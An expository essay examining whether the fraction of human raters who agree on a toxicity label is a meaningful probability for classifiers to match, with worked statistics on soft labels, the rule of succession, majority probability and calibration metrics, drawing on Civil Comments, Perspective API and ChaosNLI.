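# Is the share of raters who agree a meaningful probability for a model to match?

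## What the rater share is and why models are asked to match it

A content classifier is a program that reads text and returns a number for how likely the text is to be harmful. News sites use classifiers to sort reader comments, and AI developers use them to clean training data and check what a chatbot writes. To build one, developers usually start with people called raters, who read thousands of sample texts and label each as, say, toxic or not toxic. Raters often disagree, and the fraction of a text's raters who gave it a particular label is its rater share. Some developers train and test their classifiers against that fraction, and users then read the output as a probability. But a probability has to refer to some event, and the people who build and use these systems have not agreed on which event this one describes.

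### One comment, two targets

Suppose ten people read a comment and seven of them call it toxic. The developer has to turn those votes into a target, the number the model should produce for that comment. The target is 1 if the developer uses the majority label, which is the label most raters gave, and 0.7 if the developer uses a soft label, which keeps the rater share.

During training, a formula turns the gap between the model's output and the target into a penalty, and the software adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. For yes/no labels the usual penalty is cross-entropy. With output *p* and target *q* it equals

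−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the target is 1, the second half drops out and the penalty is −log *p*, which keeps falling as *p* climbs towards 1. If the target is 0.7, the penalty falls until *p* reaches 0.7 and then rises again. (Its slope is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only where *p* = *q*.) In numbers, using natural logarithms:

| Model's output | Penalty with the majority label (1) | Penalty with the soft label (0.7) |
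|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

An output of 0.99 has almost no loss against the majority label, but against the soft label its loss is twice that of an output of 0.50.

The formula is also linear in *q*, so the penalty against 0.7 equals the average penalty against the ten individual votes, seven 1s and three 0s. Training a model on soft labels therefore in effect teaches it to predict single votes.

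Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. This discourages exaggeration, but the labels, not the rule, determine which event that probability describes.

A real model also has to handle comments it has never seen, and it gives similar outputs to comments it cannot tell apart. For a group of such comments, a model trained on soft labels learns to output their average rater share, while one trained on majority labels learns to output the fraction whose majority label is 1. If ninety of a hundred such comments have a rater share of 0.6 and ten have a share of 0.1, the average share is 0.55, but the fraction with a toxic majority is 0.9. Two models could therefore return 0.55 and 0.9 for the same text, and each output would be correct for the labels that model was trained on.

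### Civil Comments

The Civil Comments data come from a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the plugin shut down, its makers left the comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had crowd workers label them for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting set of 1.8 million comments, of which 8% count as toxic. The paper defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation, and calls the task "inherently complex and subjective".

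Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The published data reduce those answers to one toxicity value between 0 and 1. According to the dataset page at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, this value is the fraction of raters who assigned the toxicity attribute to the comment. Anyone who trains directly on this rater share is using soft labels.

Each value usually comes from between 3 and 10 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, though a few comments went to thousands. The example on the data card at Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* had four raters. Four yes/no votes can only produce shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so that comment could never have had a target of 0.7, whatever the wider public thinks of it.

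Jigsaw has worked with both kinds of target. It ran a public competition on this data that turned the share into a yes-or-no target. Any comment at 0.5 or above counted as toxic, so two votes out of four were enough. When Jigsaw later released the individual raters' answers, the stated idea was that data scientists would predict the probability that an individual finds a comment toxic. VentureBeat gave the example of 7 raters in 10 becoming a 70% likelihood that "someone" will. "Someone" has to mean one person picked at random, because if three readers each have an independent 70% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 97%.

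### Perspective API

Jigsaw's own classifier is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017. A website or researcher sends in a text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put its peak load at 500 million requests a day. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, on the service's site, describes the score as based on the "perceived impact" a text may have in a conversation. Its definition of toxicity is much the same as the one in Civil Comments.

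According to a copy of Google's documentation on the site of ModsysML, a moderation software project, between 3 and 10 raters tag each training comment, and if 6 out of 10 tag it as toxic, the label is 0.6. Google's official wording for the score was stronger. A comment like "You are an idiot" may get 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". A GitHub user quoted this wording when asking whether a different company's toxicity scores were also probabilities or measured "the extent of the toxicity". The question was reasonable, since a 0.8 on a severity scale would look the same.

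Researchers have adopted the official interpretation of Perspective's scores. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) repeats the official sentence, using a score of 0.7 and 7 people in 10. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) treats the score as roughly the probability that a randomly chosen user would call the content toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains Perspective's output using the 6-out-of-10 rule for labels.

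That last step confuses the label with the score. A label of 0.6 is a record of what ten raters did, while a score is a prediction about a comment that usually no rater has seen. The phrase "8 out of 10 people" also extends the prediction from crowd workers to people in general. The prediction can also be wrong. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a score of 0.83 for an enthusiastic compliment containing a swear word, which every rater in that study found not at all toxic.

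The documentation is not consistent about what a score means either. In the ModsysML copy, a passage on moderation explains a score of 0.9 as 9 out of 10 people considering the comment toxic. The next sentence suggests that large publishers spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, "comments about which the model is uncertain", which treats a middling score as a sign of the model's uncertainty rather than of disagreement among readers. A score of 0.5 could come from a model with strong evidence that readers will split evenly, or from one with no evidence about whether nearly everyone or almost no one will object.

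Statisticians draw a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much anyone learned, as with the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A probability of 0.5 does not by itself indicate which kind it represents, and it is debatable whether a split among raters is either kind.

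The standard test of whether scores match how people voted is calibration: among the cases that a forecaster gives probability *p*, the event should happen in a fraction *p*. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, applied this test to Perspective's scores for tweets aimed at candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores, had five trained annotators label each one, and took the majority label as the event. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of a toxic majority. Using a single annotator's label as the event would not have fixed the mismatch, because each of the five annotators also labelled tweets toxic much less often than the scores implied.

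Part of the gap may come from a step after training. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and they conclude that a score does not correspond to annotator agreement at all. If 0.7 is the right probability of a toxic label when half of all comments are toxic, it falls to about 17% on a forum like Civil Comments, where 8% are toxic. This calculation multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by 8/92, and it assumes that toxic comments look the same in both places, as do harmless ones. It is only an illustration, since Vidgen's tweets were a different population with different raters. But a model's score can be trained to match the rater share and no longer match it by the time it reaches the user.

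Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and that the company will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discourse, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

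Researchers relied on scores they could not check, and Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. If the score was the share of people who would object to a text, then either readers had changed their minds about thousands of prompts between the two versions, or at least one version had the share wrong for many of them.

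Hartmann and colleagues still treat the rater share as the right thing for a model to match. They criticize Perspective because its score reflected the model's confidence instead, and one of their ten requirements for a successor is that its score should reflect how much people agree.

### Bielik Guard

Newer systems are already trained to match the rater share. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents two small classifiers for Polish text that cover hate and aggression, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. The developers trained the models on the percentage of raters who put a text in each category, using cross-entropy with soft labels. They also tried a squared-error penalty, which worked less well.

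Their reasons are typical of why people ask a model to match the share. They want the model to treat a text that 66% of raters call hateful differently from one that every rater calls hateful, and a majority label would erase the difference. Keeping the percentage also lets whoever deploys the model choose the cut-off, according to whether missed hate or wrongly blocked posts matter more. They hold that disagreement between raters is informative, a sign of ambiguity, cultural context and individual moral intuition. They treat safety as a matter of social consensus, and they leave out the usual statistics of agreement between raters because, they argue, these assume a single correct label.

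The tests reintroduce a single correct label for each text. To compute standard accuracy measures, Wróbel and colleagues count a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters said so, and they treat a model output of at least 0.5 as a yes. If four of seven raters call a text hateful, the share is 57%, and a model that matched it perfectly would output 0.57. That output counts as a yes, but the correct label is no, so the test records a false alarm. A developer could remove this mismatch by also moving the model's cut-off to 0.6, but the model would still be trained to predict the share of raters who said yes and tested on whether that share was high enough.

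The same misreading is possible when the share is used to decide what to remove. To calculate the expected cost of leaving a comment up or taking it down, Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the Civil Comments share as the probability that the comment is toxic. Yadav says explicitly that this is a modelling choice. A share of about 0.5 reflects a contested split over values and should not be read as a 50% chance that the removal is objectively wrong.

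The comment with seven votes out of ten raises the same difficulty. Its raters have all answered, so the 0.7 is no longer a forecast of their votes, and none of the seven need have been 70% sure. When a model trained on their votes gives 0.7 to a new comment, a moderator deciding what to do with that comment needs to know what the 0.7 is a probability of.

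## The different events the number could describe

When a model gives a new comment a score of 0.7, the number could be the probability of at least four events:

1. A rater drawn at random from some population would call the comment toxic. The chance of this is the next-rater probability.
2. More than half of that population would call it toxic. The chance of this is the majority probability.
3. The comment in fact meets a standard, such as a site's written rule. The chance of this is the standard-met probability.
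4. One particular reader, say the person the comment replies to, will find it harmful.

The probabilities of these events can differ widely for the same comment. Suppose a news site bans insults aimed at other commenters, and somebody answers a post with "typical of people who never finished school". If researchers have asked every reader of the site and exactly 60% call the reply toxic, the next-rater probability is 0.6 and the majority probability is 1. A moderator who has read the whole exchange might be 95% sure that the reply breaks the rule. If the two commenters are old friends who talk like this every day, the chance that the reply hurts the recipient's feelings is close to zero.

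### The argument for matching the share

The usual case for training a model on the rater share concerns the next-rater probability. It has three premises:

1. The raters are exchangeable draws from a population. Roughly, it makes no difference which members of the population happened to vote.
2. The share of yes votes then estimates the chance that the next person drawn from that population says yes.
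3. People should read the model's score as that chance.

If all three hold, the share is the right target. Baan, Aziz and colleagues come close to making this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They assume that everyone who labels a text draws a label independently from the same probability distribution. They estimate that distribution from the relative frequency of the labels, and they want the model to output the same distribution. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) says more bluntly that soft labels are the correct targets and that single labels are "collapsed approximations".

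### Exchangeable votes

Exchangeability describes what somebody expects from a series of results. Suppose a statistician hears the raters' votes one at a time. The votes are exchangeable for her if reordering them would not change the probability she gives to the series. She considers yes-yes-no as likely as no-yes-yes, and her forecast of the next vote depends only on how many yeses and noes she has heard. If she learned that the third rater calls everything toxic, or that the later raters had seen the earlier votes, the order would matter.

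Exchangeable votes need not be independent, so nine yeses in a row can be a good reason to expect another. Those nine yeses would not change the prediction for the tenth vote if the votes were independent and the chance of a yes were already known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes Bruno de Finetti's proof that exchangeable expectations always match those of someone who thinks every result has the same fixed chance θ of being a yes. This person does not know θ, so they spread their belief over its possible values. Each way of spreading belief over θ corresponds to exactly one exchangeable rule for predicting the next result. The theorem applies only to a series that could go on forever. Two people who always vote against each other can have exchangeable votes, but no fixed θ could produce them. This limit hardly matters for ten raters out of millions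 of readers.

De Finetti took the theorem as a reason to do without θ. If a gambler's expectations about a coin already determine how he should bet, he doesn't need to assume that the coin also has an unknown true chance of landing heads. With raters, θ is less mysterious because it is the share of the population who would say yes, which a researcher with enough money could find by asking everyone.

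Without exchangeability, the share may not be a probability of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a class made up of the article's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a 1/2 probability of being less than seven feet tall. The share who agree on a panel of two moderators, a lawyer and seven of the commenter's friends would also be only a tally, because it is hard to name a population from which the next member would come. Real rater pools are better than such a panel, though how well they represent a site's readers depends on who the raters are and what the developer asked them.

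### The next rater and the majority

To turn ten votes into a probability, the statistician also needs a prior, meaning a view about θ before any votes come in. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* yes votes out of *n*, the chance that the next rater says yes is then

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

as if one imaginary yes and one imaginary no had joined the count. This is Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) follows it from Bayes and Laplace, through ridicule by Venn and Keynes, to de Finetti. Researchers still use it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine labelling of hate speech on TikTok, the rule supplies one set of soft labels for 1,200 items with three to six raters each.

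Under the rule of succession, seven yes votes in ten give 8/12, or 0.67, a little below the share of 0.7. The correction is larger when a few raters all agree. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected about 32,000 personal stories from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was in the wrong. In one story the writer closes the door on a salesperson, and all seven voters blame the salesperson. The share is 1, which as a probability would mean that an eighth voter could not disagree. The rule gives 8/9 if each vote is counted only as blaming the salesperson or not.

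Premise 2 is therefore roughly right. The share estimates the next-rater probability, but poorly when there are few votes. A developer who trains on soft labels can usually skip the correction, because the model averages over many similar comments and the errors in their shares tend to cancel.

The majority probability needs the whole range of possible values for θ. Seven yeses and three noes turn the flat prior into a curve with height 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The next-rater probability is the mean of this curve, 8/12. The majority probability is the area under the part of the curve above θ = 1/2, which comes to 1816/2048, or about 0.89. The same calculation for other votes gives:

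| Yes votes | Rater share | Next-rater probability | Majority probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99997 |
| 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 550 of 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.999 |

The probability that the next rater says yes and the probability that most of the population would say yes are different quantities, and more data won't make them converge. Three yes votes out of four and seven out of ten give exactly the same next-rater probability, but the majority probability is higher with ten votes. After seventy yes votes out of a hundred, the next rater still has a 30% chance of saying no, while there is less than 1 chance in 30,000 that most of the population would say no. More votes at the same share barely change the next-rater probability, but they move the majority probability towards 0 or 1 unless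 the population is split exactly in half.

The probability of a yes majority label in a typical dataset falls between the next-rater probability and the majority probability, because a small panel can disagree with the population by chance. Suppose 60% of the population would say yes about a comment. A single rater says yes 60% of the time, a panel of three has a yes majority 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one 98% of the time. A model trained on the majority labels of three raters would therefore learn a number much closer to the next-rater probability than to the majority probability for that comment.

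Both probabilities also depend on the prior. Most comments on a news site offend few people, so a statistician might start from the equivalent of one yes and nine noes instead of one of each. Seven votes in ten then give a next-rater probability of 8/20, or 0.40, and the majority probability drops from 0.89 to 0.18. With the same prior, seventy votes in a hundred give a next-rater probability of 0.65 and a majority probability of 0.999. The influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it still matters with only the three to ten raters behind a typical Civil Comments value.

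A model scoring a new comment has no votes to go on, and its single output doesn't show how uncertain its estimate of θ is. As with Perspective, a score of 0.5 can mean that raters would split evenly, or that all or none of them would agree, with equal probability. One vote would reveal all the others in the second case, but if an even split is known, it would reveal nothing about the next vote.

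To remedy this, Lourie and colleagues propose having the model produce a curve over θ. For a yes/no question, it outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like counts of yes and no votes. The mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the ordinary score, and the total, *a* + *b*, determines how concentrated the curve is around it. The score is 0.5 whether *a* and *b* are both 100 or both 0.1, but nearly all the curve's weight lies close to one half in the first case, and most of it lies near 0 and 1 in the second. Training such a model requires a different penalty formula and the vote counts, which can't be recovered from the share alone. The curve gives both the next-rater probability and the majority probability.

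### A standard, or one reader

Even a complete count of votes would not settle the standard-met probability. Suppose every reader of a site has voted, and 70% say that a comment breaks the rule against personal attacks. The next-rater probability is 0.7 and the majority probability is 1, but estimating the chance that the comment really breaks the rule requires an assumption about how well readers apply it. If each reader is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certainly right. But the majority could easily be wrong if most readers missed that the comment was a joke.

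The Dawid–Skene model is a popular way to supply that assumption. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes it as assuming that each item has a true label and estimating how well each rater identifies it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a paper by TikTok researchers, applies both Dawid–Skene and the rule of succession to the same votes and treats both sets of results as soft labels. But the rule of succession predicts another vote, while Dawid–Skene gives the probability of a true label, which no vote can reveal directly.

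*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* also covers a simpler recipe, which raises *e* to the power of each vote count and divides each result by their sum. Seven votes to three then become *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + *e*³), or 0.98. Starting from even odds and assuming that each rater is independently right 73% of the time gives the same result. Two developers could therefore use targets of 0.70 and 0.98 for the same ten votes, and both could truthfully report that they trained on soft labels.

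If all anyone knows about a particular reader is that she belongs to the population, the share is a sensible forecast of her reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general idea the Principle of Direct Probability, which says that someone who knows how often a thing happens in a suitable class should expect it to that degree. The principle needs an exception for people who know more. Suppose that 90% of one half of the population would object to a comment, and 50% of the other half would. The overall share is 0.7, but that is the wrong forecast for a reader whose half is known. The probability for a reader in the first half is 0.9, or much less if she did not object to the last twenty similar comments.

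Pei and Jurgens's 2023 work on politeness found that raters' demographics meaningfully influenced their labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* reasonably cites this finding as a reason to keep the full distribution of votes, but the distribution does not show which votes came from people like the reader in question.

### How people read the score

If raters are exchangeable, the share who agree estimates a genuine probability. Premise 3 instead concerns how people should interpret the model's score, which depends on what they want to know.

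Lourie and colleagues want to know what a community thinks. They place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies the moral judgments people make, rather than prescriptive ethics, which is about what people ought to do. Premise 3 holds for this purpose, because a prediction that 90% of the forum will blame the salesperson can be correct even if all of those people are being unfair.

The target in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* is *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given text *x*. This notation doesn't show whether *y* is the label the next rater will give or the category the text really belongs to. The paper claims that when raters systematically disagree, their votes together estimate this probability far better than any single vote. That is true if *y* is the next rater's label. If *y* is the text's real category, the claim also needs an assumption about rater accuracy.

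A moderator enforcing a written rule wants the standard-met probability, and could easily mistake a 0.7 labelled "toxicity" for it. Research on weather forecasts offers some indirect evidence of how often people make this sort of mistake. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day 3 times in 10. About two-thirds of the respondents in New York chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believed it would rain.

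That last group mistook the probability of an event for a share of opinion. Readers can easily make the opposite mistake with a toxicity score trained on votes, taking a share of opinion for the probability of an event. Experience may not prevent such mistakes, since people who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives interpreted them only slightly better (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations can add to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained its percentages both as the meteorologist's certainty and as the number of regions that would get rain. Perspective's documentation similarly mixed agreement among readers with the model's own uncertainty.

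The analogy is limited. These were members of the public, not trained moderators, and their misreadings barely affected what they would do. On average they would take an umbrella at a 51% to 56% chance of rain, whichever meaning they had chosen. A moderator's misreading could matter more. Suppose a site removes comments only when it is at least 90% sure that they break a rule, and a comment scores 0.7 because 70% of readers would say it does. If the moderator reads 0.7 as the standard-met probability, the comment stays up. But if readers are fairly reliable and err independently, a 70% vote makes a violation almost certain.

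Even if toxicity consisted simply in how people react, leaving no further fact for the raters to get wrong, the share of raters who agree would not be the right number. A standard based on reactions still needs a threshold for how many people must react. If a comment counts as toxic when most readers would call it toxic, the probability that it meets the standard is the probability that a majority would call it toxic. After 70 of 100 raters have called it toxic, that probability is nearly 1, so a score of 0.7 is far too low.

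Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that experts always specify the class of events a probability refers to. For example, a toxicity score could come with the sentence "about 70 in 100 people like our raters would call this comment toxic". A moderator who read that would at least know she still had to work out whether the comment broke the rule.

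## What calibration demands when raters split

Once a score refers to a definite event, researchers can test it by checking how often the event happens. Let *Z* be a model's score for a comment picked at random, and let *Y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *z* that it gives,

P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = *z*) = *z*

For example, the event happens for 70% of the comments that score 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from this ideal. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write it as

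ECE = E[ |P(*Y* = 1 | *Z*) − *Z*| ]

where E stands for the average over comments. A model rarely gives two comments exactly the same score, so in practice researchers sort comments into bins of similar scores. In each bin they compare the average score with the fraction of comments for which the event happened, and they weight the gap by the size of the bin. Suppose 60 comments score about 0.2 and the event happens for 15 of them, while 40 comments score about 0.8 and it happens for 26. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

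Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If half the comments in a bin score 0.62 and the event happens for 72% of them, and the other half score 0.78 and it happens for 68%, the bin's average score and event rate are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

In the formula, *Y* can be any event, such as the next rater's vote, the majority label, or whether the comment broke a rule. The same scores will usually have a different ECE for each.

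### Right on average, wrong about every comment

An ECE of zero is weak evidence that a model's score is right for any single comment. Suppose half the comments in a large set have a rater share of 0.9, the other half have a share of 0.1, and a model gives every comment 0.5. If researchers ask one random rater about each comment, about half the votes will be yes, as the model predicted. The model is perfectly calibrated for the next rater's vote, but its score is off by 0.4 on every comment. Similarly, on Civil Comments, where 8% of comments count as toxic, a program that outputs 0.08 for every comment is perfectly calibrated.

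The result also depends on the mix of comments. On a site where four comments in five are of the 0.9 kind, raters say yes 74% of the time, and the same scores of 0.5 have an ECE of 0.24. The forum post *What is calibration?* argues that, in general, a forecaster's result on a calibration test depends on how the tester organised the questions as well as on what the forecaster knows.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, uses a standard decomposition that shows what calibration leaves out. The average squared gap between a model's scores and the rater shares equals

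reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the average score and the average share in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution is how far the bins' average shares lie from the overall average, and it is high when the model separates comments that most people object to from those that few do. Uncertainty is how much the shares vary from comment to comment, which no model can change. For the two comments above, uncertainty is 0.16. The model that always outputs 0.5 and a model that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 both have a reliability of zero and an ECE of zero. The first has a resolution of zero, so the squared gap between its scores and the shares is 0.16, while the second has a resolution of 0.16, which brings that gap to zero.

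Weather forecasters mostly can't check the probability they gave for a single day against a frequency, because each day happens only once. But researchers can ask a hundred people to label the same comment and compare the model's score with the fraction who chose that label. Baan and colleagues build on this by defining a model as calibrated when, for each text separately, its probability for a label equals the fraction of people who would choose that label.

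This item-by-item check works only for the next-rater probability. More ratings can make a researcher surer of what the majority thinks, and perhaps of whether a comment broke a rule, but each of those questions still has only one yes-or-no answer per comment, like whether it rained on a particular day.

Few datasets have enough ratings for the check. If 70% of a population would say yes to a comment, the share among 100 raters will usually be within 0.09 of 0.7, but the share among five could easily be 0.4 or 1. A model that output exactly 0.7 would therefore have an average squared gap of 0.7 × 0.3 / 5 = 0.042 from the share of five raters. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) estimated this noise for 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each graded for severity by five raters. They simulated a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of raters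 would split, and its squared error was still 0.069.

Bisharat and colleagues' real models had errors of 0.32 to 0.34 on comments where all five raters agreed, but only 0.06 to 0.07 where the raters split three to two. They say this is because models trained on soft labels rarely make predictions close to certainty. Chance probably contributes too. When 70% of a population would pick a label, five random raters all pick it 17% of the time, and a model that correctly outputs 0.7 then looks badly underconfident.

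With at least two independent ratings per item, researchers can estimate the noise and subtract it. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) develops measures corrected in this way for medical diagnoses on which experts disagree. Two ratings per item are also enough to show what is wrong with the model that gives everything 0.5. Two raters agree 82% of the time on comments with shares of 0.9 or 0.1, but only 50% of the time on comments with a true share of 0.5. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to models that predict a range of possible shares. With *k* ratings per item, researchers can check the predicted pattern of *k* answers. As *k* grows, this approaches a full check of how the shares are spread among items that get the same prediction.

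### A perfect model with a poor ECE

Suppose 70% of raters call each of ten comments toxic, and a model matches that share by outputting 0.7 every time. The majority label for all ten comments is "toxic", so a researcher who tests the model against majority labels will find an accuracy of 1, a confidence of 0.7 and an ECE of 0.3. The model could bring its ECE down to zero only by outputting 1 for all ten, which would ignore three raters in ten. Baan and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and concluded that researchers should not measure ECE against majority labels when people really disagree.

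They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which raters read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI contains about 1,500 items from each of three older datasets, with 100 new ratings per item. No more than three of the five original raters had agreed on any of these items. All 100 new raters accepted that if a man running a marathon talks to his friend, there is a man running, but they split 35, 31 and 34 on whether a woman who crafts a design on a loom is sewing.

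With three possible labels, ECE compares the probability of the model's top label with how often that label is right. Baan and colleagues calculated ECE for RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on one of the older datasets, and for an "oracle" that output the share of the 100 raters who chose each label.

They also tried RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident models. A neural network computes a raw score for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion. For a yes/no question this raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) into 0.81 (about 4.4 to 1). Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even and temperatures below 1 make them less even, but the top label stays the same.

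| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean distance from the rater shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Its top label is always the majority label, so its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence. An ECE of 0.25 means that the most popular label got about 75% of the votes on average. For a model like this, ECE measures only how much the raters disagreed.

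Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but brought it only slightly closer to the human answers. Very bad predictions became rarer, and so did nearly perfect ones. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the test items themselves, so even the 0.03 is a best case. For comparison, they also treated random panels of 20 raters as if they were models. Two such panels had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa's errors reached much higher than either panel's with or without scaling. (The panels had a small advantage, because their votes were among the 100 that served as the reference.)

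Kohli found the same reversal between two models, one trained on ChaosNLI's majority labels and the other on soft labels based on all 100 raters. Against majority labels, the model trained on them was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.036 versus 0.098. Against the rater shares, the model trained on soft labels was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.031 versus 0.090.

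ECE against majority labels is still a sound measure for someone who wants to know which label will win. The majority label is a definite outcome, since 100 people vote and one label gets the most votes. For the ten comments, the more popular label wins with probability close to 1, so the oracle's 0.7 is too low for this purpose, and its ECE of 0.3 correctly measures the error. The metric is wrong only for someone who wants the next-rater probability. Baan and colleagues go too far when they call the majority class "not a meaningful statistic to calibrate against", because some sites may want to remove whatever most readers object to.

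Their argument is stronger for items like the woman at the loom, where the winning label had one vote more than the runner-up and another 100 raters could easily have produced a different winner. The majority label of that panel is still a definite event, but few people would have a reason to care about it.

In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), a later paper, Baan, Fernández and the same two colleagues explain that a classifier's probability can be read as the chance that the model's answer is correct or as the fraction of people who would give that answer. They point out that the "event" in the usual explanation of calibration can refer to either. They think users need both numbers. They recommend that the classifier's output represent the human answers, and that developers predict the model's mistakes another way, such as with a separate module.

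### Absolute error and squared error

The 2022 paper recommends replacing ECE with total variation distance, the measure in the last row of the table above. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the model's probabilities and the rater shares. For a yes/no question, it is the absolute difference between the score and the share. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, which would mean a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

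That is false when the share comes from a single vote. Suppose 70% of a population would call a comment toxic, and one random member votes. If the model's score is *p*, the absolute error is 1 − *p* after a yes and *p* after a no, so the expected error is

0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*

If 70% of raters choose a label and a model gives that label probability *p*, the expected absolute error keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. The Brier score uses the squared error instead. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The expected log score, which has the same formula as cross-entropy, is also lowest there.

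| Score | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A developer who picked models by their absolute error on single votes would therefore favour those that output 1 whenever most people would say yes. Baan and colleagues criticised ECE against majority labels for favouring the same models.

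Expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the shares a panel might produce, and larger panels generally bring that median closer to the population share. If 70% of the population would say yes, the median for a panel of five is four votes, so the best prediction is 0.8 rather than 0.7. For a panel of 100, as in ChaosNLI, the median is 0.7, so this distortion does not affect those results.

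When a model cannot tell comments apart, absolute error can favor the wrong probability, even if panels are large enough to measure the share of raters who say yes to each comment exactly. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar-looking comments have a share of 0.1 and 40 have a share of 0.9. The next rater says yes 42% of the time, so the correct score is 0.42, which is also where squared error is lowest. But absolute error is lowest at 0.1, where it averages 0.32, compared with 0.38 at 0.42.

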